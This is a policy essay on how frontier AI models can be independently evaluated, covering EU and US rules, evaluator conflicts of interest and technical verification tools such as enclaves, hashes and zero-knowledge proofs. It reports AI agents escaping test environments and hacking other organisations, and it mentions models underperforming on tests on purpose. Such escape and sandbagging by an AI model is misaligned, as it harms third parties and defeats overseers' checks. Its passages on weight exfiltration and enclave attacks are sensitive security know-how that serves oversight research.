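METR has disclosed its ties to AI companies and published the limits of the investigation, which were unflattering to both OpenAI and the investigators. These disclosures let readers judge the conflict of interest, but they do not remove it. Having someone other than OpenAI choose the investigators would have been a stronger safeguard, especially after an incident that had harmed another company.

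The assessors have different payment arrangements. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and it doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Apollo believes a profession of evaluators needs a steady income, as accountants have. However, Enron paid the accountants who approved its misleading accounts, which is a reason to be careful about who pays evaluators.

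Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. This conflict of interest matters less while Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers, and would matter more if the public relied on its verdict.

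OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the programme's rules, which include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" that make an evaluator wait before taking certain other work, for instance at a rival developer. The wait gives OpenAI some protection against an assessor taking its methods to a competitor. It could also discourage good candidates, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and an expert barred from most of them would have little to evaluate.

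## Government evaluators in the European Union and the United States

METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. A government with the right law can choose its own evaluators, order a company to admit them and fine it for refusing. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026. The United States still relies mostly on voluntary agreements. A bill in Congress would make audits compulsory, but developers would choose their own auditors, in some cases from a list of government-licensed firms.

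### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", a category that includes frontier models. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

The Commission can begin by demanding the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the article that grants this power.

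If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of outside experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

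The European Commission's detailed rules for evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it request access to a model's weights, which Article 92 does not mention. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may also request access to the source code and the computers that run the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. Its requests may cover everything the company's own employees can access, and more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could object to handing over weights if the Commission could answer its question through an interface.

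The Commission can also make a company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them next time. But companies also use logs to detect copying of their models' weights, so without them a company has to rely more on the evaluators' honesty and security.

Under Article 101, a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

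### Who the experts are, and how a company can object

The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate an AI model. It can find them through an open call, hire them under the EU's normal spending rules, or pick members of the scientific panel directly. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work carefully and objectively.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts would count against most of the organisations with recent experience inside a frontier company, including METR and Apollo Research. The Commission could still appoint these organisations, because it only has to take such ties into account. If it applied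 the test strictly, it might have to rely on people who had never seen a frontier developer's internal systems.

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In its call for candidates, it required 80% of members to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons, who have done much of the work on testing frontier models. The Commission can get around this limit by hiring experts from outside the panel.

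A company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. It can send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that the expert does not meet the criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. For example, OpenAI might discover that an academic appointed to evaluate its model advised Google eight months ago. The Commission would have to consider that contract, but it could reasonably decide that one short job did not compromise her independence. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if Google were still paying her.

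An AI developer in Europe that objects to an evaluator must prove its objection, and the Commission may still reject it. The rules do not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, so the developer cannot use it to gain time. An IAEA member state, by contrast, can remove an inspector without giving a reason.

The experts also have some protection from the Commission. The regulation lists three grounds for ending an appointment: a proven objection, serious doubts about the expert's independence after a change in circumstances, and failure to keep information secure. Reaching an unwelcome conclusion is not one of them, though the Commission could still decide not to hire that expert again.

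### Who decides what is secret

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's experts have the same duties and must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires EU officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave their jobs.

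If the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine, it decides which documents are confidential. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version with a short description of each missing passage. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also release confidential material if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object, and if the company does, it must wait at least another week after issuing a formal decision. Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the company decides what stays confidential.

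A company under investigation also has a right to see the evidence against it, which may contain another company's secrets. Suppose the Commission built a case against OpenAI partly on Hugging Face's security logs. OpenAI's engineers would see only a redacted version. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom OpenAI had hired and named in advance, would normally see the full logs, perhaps only at the Commission's offices. They could not share the contents with OpenAI. If one of them took a job with OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they would have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer had the files.

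The public may learn less from the Commission's evaluators than from evaluators chosen by companies. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation. METR and Apollo have described what companies withheld, but an expert who must keep professional secrets could not do so freely.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Companies will probably arrange most testing in Europe themselves, without the Commission's experts. Under the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, a company tests models with systemic risk internally and also arranges outside evaluations. The outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

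A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also proceed without an outside evaluation if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer could abuse this second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

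The AI Office is still working out what to expect of independent external evaluators. It has held a workshop on their qualifications and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office also uses the Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

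The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

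Some of the AI Office's requests concerned the summer's break-ins, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the AI Office's requests also covered external evaluation.

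By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. No public report suggests that it has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

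It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins, a question also raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they are outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter disagree, saying the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

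The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's case would be easier if a model involved was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, because the exemption ends once a model is on sale.

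If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to examine a model that a company uses only internally. The public would then have little independent information about such models at OpenAI, since Transluce may not publish results about them.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The main government evaluator in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The companies had no legal duty to sign. The centre could choose its own staff to do the testing.

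CAISSI has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Outsiders have had trouble finding out what companies agreed to. In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

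Later that month, President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary White House safety pact. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this pact when they admitted outside evaluators. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News.

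The Associated Press also reported problems at CAISSI. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit of one developer would cost several million dollars a year, so the budget would pay for only a few. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

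Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters had relayed a similar account in October from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

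Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report gives an example of a changed finding. It is more worrying that publication has ended, because readers can no longer check whether findings have been changed. Publication ended before the October plan, but around April the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly, so the timing does not show whether the White House was responsible.

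Congress could make the centre harder to close by establishing it in law, as would a draft bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the bill, the director would still depend on a politician for the job, because the Commerce Secretary would make the appointment.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace some of these promises with legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In late November Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

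The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the US House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

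The second check is broader but would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An "independent verification organization" would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The developer would choose its verifier from those licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

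| | Who chooses the evaluator? | Can the developer avoid a particular evaluator? | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | Only by proving that the expert fails the legal criteria | Mainly the Commission |
| CAISSI testing | CAISSI | Yes, since testing is voluntary | CAISSI, which has stopped publishing |
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | The developer | Yes, by hiring another | The developer, on grounds listed in the bill |
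| FRONTIER Act verification | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes, by hiring another | The developer, but the Under Secretary can review its redactions |

Both the auditor and the verifier would get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, without redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer could restrict how the two worked. It could make an auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Its restrictions on a verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limits in its report.

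At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not persuade the verifier to soften a finding before the government read it. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets and material that might harm public safety, national security, cybersecurity or privacy, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary would rule within 30 days, reading the full text if necessary.

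The public could not obtain the redacted material through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts reports that verifiers give the government. This exemption would make companies more willing to share information with verifiers. It would also make the Under Secretary's rulings on redactions more important, since few other people could check them.

Policy Gradients, a blog of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill would create a market of competing verifiers and attract talented people, including former engineers from AI companies. It traces the idea to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators.

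Verifiers might compete by being lenient, because developers would hire them. The bill sets no minimum contract length, so a developer could replace a verifier after a harsh report. The Under Secretary could discourage leniency by revoking the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate precautions. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Accountants can be sued for approving false accounts, which gives them another reason to be careful.

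Under the federal bill, a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reports, according to the same summary. It targets laws such as California's SB 53. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. The federal bill would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, which might have covered the break-in.

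### Access through subpoenas

The US government can already force companies to hand over some safety records. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

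A company cannot refuse a subpoena because it objects to the investigator, although it can ask a court to narrow the demand. The FTC could therefore get internal emails that Anthropic would not show METR. But the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices, so it is better placed to find out whether a company misled its customers about a safeguard than whether the safeguard works. To test the safeguard, it would need technical experts and access to the model.

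### Independence from companies and from politicians

Unlike METR, a government evaluator with the legal power to demand access does not need to please a company to keep it. A developer that shut out the Commission's experts would risk a fine and perhaps exclusion from the European market. CAISI is a government body but tests models by agreement, so companies can still pressure it by threatening to withdraw.

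Government evaluators depend on politicians for their jobs and budgets. Politicians may want a national company to look safe so that it can sell more or stay ahead of China. They may also want a harsh report on a company that has criticised them, or on a foreign competitor. This danger exists in the European Union as well as the United States, because the Commission is led by politicians and has its own reasons to favour European developers. Its independence rules mostly cover experts' ties to AI companies and include little about ties to governments.

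The FRONTIER Act would expose evaluators to pressure from both developers and politicians. The developer would hire the verifier, and an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary could revoke the verifier's licence. That official would also have to judge whether precautions were adequate, which under the bill means deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A politician could greatly influence that judgement in either direction without openly breaking the law.

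Pressure from politicians may also be harder to see than pressure from companies. METR could tell its readers about Anthropic's redactions, but the Associated Press had to rely on former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect staff still at CAISI. A government could reduce the problem by giving its evaluator a director with a fixed term, a budget set several years ahead and a duty to publish. It could also let private evaluators keep working, since a minister who wanted to hide a result would have to worry that METR might publish a similar one.

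### Demands for another country's secrets

Most companies the Commission might evaluate are American. If the Commission asked OpenAI for the weights of an unreleased model, the US government might see this as a foreign power obtaining a trade secret and a possible cyberweapon. The Commission's promise of confidentiality would not fully remove that concern, because spies could steal the weights from its computers or recruit one of its experts.

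The United States has already limited what nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors may see or take away. It would probably protect model weights as closely, and at most let European experts use a model on American computers. The Commission's rules allow this, because the Commission sets the conditions of access in each case and does not have to take a copy of the model.

If American law barred the company from showing the weights to foreigners, the company could obey the Commission only by breaking that law, and it might prefer to withdraw the model from Europe. Withdrawal would keep a model that the Commission could not check out of the European market, but the Commission would have learned nothing about the risks of the model's use elsewhere. Europeans could still be harmed if the model escaped from a test in California.

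Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance on how to handle each other's secrets. Article 78 already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. For example, an American evaluator could test the weights and share its results with Europe. But the Commission would have to trust a centre that has stopped publishing and whose staff reportedly answer to the White House. The American government would be just as wary if China demanded an American model's weights and promised to protect them under Chinese confidentiality rules.

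## Technical means of inspecting a model without copying it

A developer or government would have less reason to refuse an evaluator who could check a claim about a model without being able to copy it. This is already possible for some claims, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure audit systems in use lag behind what is possible.

Suppose a developer declares a new model whose weights are one trillion numbers, called parameters. An inspector has to confirm that the model passed a test by correctly answering no more than 50 of 1,000 questions about growing dangerous viruses. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspector wants to keep the questions secret because a developer who had seen them could train its next model to get them wrong.

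### Supervised work on the developer's premises

The inspector could run the test at the developer's office, on the developer's equipment, while an employee watches. This method is ready now, since METR already works at Anthropic on company equipment. The main drawback is that it takes people's time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready.

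The inspector has to trust the developer's computer. The name on the screen does not prove which model is answering, so the developer could substitute a weaker one. The developer could also record the inspector's questions as its machine processes them. The developer also has to trust the inspector not to repeat what they see and hear in the office.

### A secured room with a limit on outgoing data

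The developer can make the weights much harder to steal by keeping them in a secured area and limiting how much data can leave it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting models from the most capable attackers, recommends building this limit into the hardware so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

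If each parameter of the declared model takes up two bytes, and the limit is one gigabyte a day, then:

1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

2 terabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days

Copying the weights would take about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the method of attack makes no difference, because an attacker cannot steal more data than is sent out of the building.

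However, a thief might not need an exact copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance. If the declared model could be compressed equally well, the thief would need only 125 days. The developer would have to reduce the limit to about 60 megabytes a day to make the theft take 2,000 days again.

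The virus test would fit within even that limit, since a thousand answers of 2,000 words each come to about 12 megabytes of plain text. An inspector who wanted to study the model's internal states would need to record far more data. If one layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for each of the 2,700 or so tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, recording that layer for the whole test would produce about 86 gigabytes. Sending that out at one gigabyte a day would take 86 days. The inspector would do better to analyse the recordings inside the secured area and take out only the conclusions.

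The limit does not protect small secrets. A one-page description of how the developer trained the model might be three kilobytes, which could leave in about a quarter of a second at the same average rate. An inspector could also memorise the main points. Software that searches the model's replies for hidden data has a similar weakness. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that such software missed some very slow leaks, and concluded that it could delay bulk theft of weights but not prevent the loss of small secrets.

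The developer therefore needs other precautions, such as keeping the training recipe away from an inspector who only has to run a virus test. It also has to search people at the door, because a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. These precautions don't help the inspector, who still has to trust the developer's computer.

### Hardware enclaves

An enclave is a protected area inside a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a report identifying the software in the enclave. The virus test could work like this:

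1. The developer and the inspector agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and reveals only whether the model passed.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed report. Both sides check that the report matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights and the inspector sends the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test, signs the result and erases the rest.

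Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this kind for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their enclave could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the test was slow and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while a less compressed version on a GPU scored 58.9%. A drop like that in a virus test could let a dangerous model pass.

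Newer enclaves include GPUs. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google DeepMind model, in such an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with unpublished questions on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. The design kept the weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial that used an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own.

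People who use an enclave normally have to trust that the chip maker and the company running the computer will not conspire against them. In the Gemini test, AVERI had to trust Google much more. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that Google's services signed and verified the enclave's report. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud computers. Some of Gemini's code was too difficult to replace with software AVERI could inspect, so AVERI agreed to let that code run without inspecting it. A rival government would probably refuse those terms, although using another company's cloud would remove part of the problem.

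The computing overhead is now small for ordinary tests. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the bigger obstacle. The overhead is larger when auditors look inside a model. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that enclave protection slowed GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, by about 7% in normal use and by 33% with tools that recorded its internal states. Most of the difference came from switching off a shortcut that reduces traffic between processors, so better software might avoid it. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the experiment.

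The declared model would need at least 25 GPUs of the type used in the Gemini test just to hold its two terabytes of weights. Enclave protection can now cover several linked GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need enclaves that span many machines, but they have not yet tried this.

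Enclaves also have serious security weaknesses. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys using a device attached to a computer's memory. SecurityWeek reports that the device cost less than $1,000 to build and that the stolen keys could defeat NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. A developer with the right key could forge a passing result for a model it had never tested.

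The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers computers in well-guarded data centres safer. But guards who work for the developer do not protect the inspector from the developer. Moving the machine to the inspector's building would instead let the inspector try to extract the weights.

Mistakes in the software can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in a system that uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages with AI. Eight were severe and might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that enclaves are unlikely to keep secrets from every government.

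Even a perfect enclave reveals the answer to the inspector's question. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, which describes a working prototype, suggests limiting each answer to yes or no. But twenty such answers can identify one possibility among about a million, so an inspector could use a series of tests to work out, for example, the model's size. The two sides should therefore agree on how many questions the inspector may ask and what they may be about.

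### Tying the result to particular weights

A signed pass means little if the developer tests one model and sells another. The inspector can compare the two using a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of the trillion parameters would produce a different hash. The developer can safely publish the hash because nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. A computer that processes one gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes to calculate the hash of the declared model.

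In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave hashes the weights, the questions and the test program, then signs the hashes together with the result. A public log stores the signed record. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave hashes the weights again and will not run the model if the new hash differs from the one in the record. The inspector no longer has to take the developer's word for which model was tested or sold.

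This works only if the product also runs in enclaves. Otherwise the developer could publish the correct hash and give customers a different model. The hash of the weights also does not cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, so the enclave would have to record those separately.

A hash cannot show how much a model has changed. Retraining the declared model slightly to improve its spelling would change the hash as much as training it to design viruses. A developer that updated its model every week would need a new virus test every week, unless the inspector agreed to exempt some changes. The inspector would need more information than the hash provides to decide which changes are harmless.

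### A data centre that both sides trust

Physical attacks on enclaves would be harder if neither side could be alone with the machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The developer's own data centre would record hashes of the models it ran. The developer would then send the declared model's weights to the neutral site, which would check them against the recorded hash, run the inspector's secret test and release only the result.

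The inspector also needs to know that the original hash came from the model the developer used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests devices that intercept the data passing between the developer's chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on a small, jointly secured cluster to see whether it produced the same results. If the developer had secretly run another model, some of the data or power use might not match the declared work.

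Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that governments could verify compliance with rules about AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on verification using special hardware ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

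Both sides would still have to trust the chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A shared data centre could also become a valuable target, because one break-in might expose the best models of several rivals. Erasing the weights after each test would reduce this danger, but only if both sides could confirm that no copy remained.

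### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer could run the declared model on its own computers and prove that each answer came from weights matching a published hash. The inspector would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's hardware, a chip maker or any guards.

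Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing method on a model with seven billion parameters. A proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check. If each of the 1,000 answers in the virus test needed one such proof, making the proofs would take about four and a half days for this model. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, it would take about 21 months for the declared model on the same equipment.

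Long answers could take more time, but a developer could use many computers at once. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer to allow this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system designed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The system's proof stays the same size however large the model is.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also offers a much faster method that takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. An inspector who ran enough checks could collect a large part of the model. The method is therefore better suited to models with public weights than to models with secret ones.

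Other researchers are trying to prove how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such a proof would take for models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. It adds up timings for separate operations on artificial data and does not test a complete training run.

Besides being slow, this method reveals the inspector's questions to the developer, who has to run them through the model to produce the proofs. The inspector would therefore have to write new questions each time, whereas an enclave could keep both the weights and the questions secret.

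### Questions that these tools cannot settle

| Inspector's question | Can these tools answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did these weights pass this test? | Yes, in an enclave, if nobody has tampered with it |
| Do customers get the same weights? | Yes, if the product also runs in enclaves that check the hash |
| Did the developer train the model as it says? | Possibly in future, but proofs for frontier models are not ready |
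| Does the developer have another, undeclared model? | Only if inspectors can account for all its large computers |
| Did staff hide an earlier result? | No |
| Was this the right test? | No |

If the enclave signs a pass, the hash matches and no secrets leak, the inspector knows that the declared model answered no more than 50 of those 1,000 questions correctly. The model could still be dangerous if the questions covered the wrong viruses, or if it had learned to underperform on tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of evaluating models is young, so inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties even with perfect security.

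The developer may also have tested many versions and declared the one that passed. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, then published the best score. A log of every test run in the enclave would expose repeated attempts there, but staff could first run similar tests on other computers. If a researcher got an alarming result in March and a manager deleted it, a valid proof about the final model in June would not reveal the result or its deletion.

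*Auditor in a box* suggests combining automatic checks with regular visits. An auditor with wide access to the company would decide which questions to ask and set up a check for each, perhaps producing one yes-or-no answer a week. The auditor would return periodically to make sure the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for problems the checks had missed. The checks would reveal very little, but the developer would still have to trust the auditor during the visits.

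Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes to find out what staff have hidden. These need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are to the company. A secret training run that needed a hundred engineers would be much harder to hide than a deleted test result, which three people might keep quiet about for years.

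## Proposals for international inspectors of AI

No international body has the authority to inspect a frontier AI model today. The European Commission comes closest, but if a developer in California or Beijing refuses access, the Commission can only fine the company or bar it from the European market. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have no authority over AI.

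Competitors could inspect each other, a new international organisation could employ inspectors, or each country could test its own models and share only its conclusions. All of these proposals are still rough, and most leave out the rules that caused the worst disputes during inspections in Iraq and Iran, such as who may refuse an inspector and what happens to one who leaks confidential information.

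### Competitors as inspectors

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, suggested in September 2026 that leading American and Chinese companies could evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). The suggestion, as reported, does not specify who would choose the individual testers, whether a company could turn one away, how much they would see, or who would punish a leak.

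An engineer from a rival company would make a very capable inspector. She would know how developers can make a weak test look strong, and her employer would want her to find faults. But her employer would also be well placed to use anything she learned about training methods. Even with only black-box access, it could collect the answers of its competitor's model and train its own model on them.

The companies might also go easy on each other. If a Chinese company could delay an American launch with a harsh report, and the American company could do the same in return, both might prefer to approve everything.

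Governments have made mutual inspection work, at least for missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and agreed to monitor each other's factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. For thirteen years, inspectors there checked that no truck leaving the factory carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

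These inspectors could answer their question from the factory gate because a missile is too big to smuggle out. They did not need to know how the factory built the missiles it was still allowed to make. An AI model's weights, however, can fit on a pocket-sized drive or be sent over a network. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could roughly estimate its computing power by counting the chips going in and out, but to find out what a model can do, they would have to go inside and work with it.

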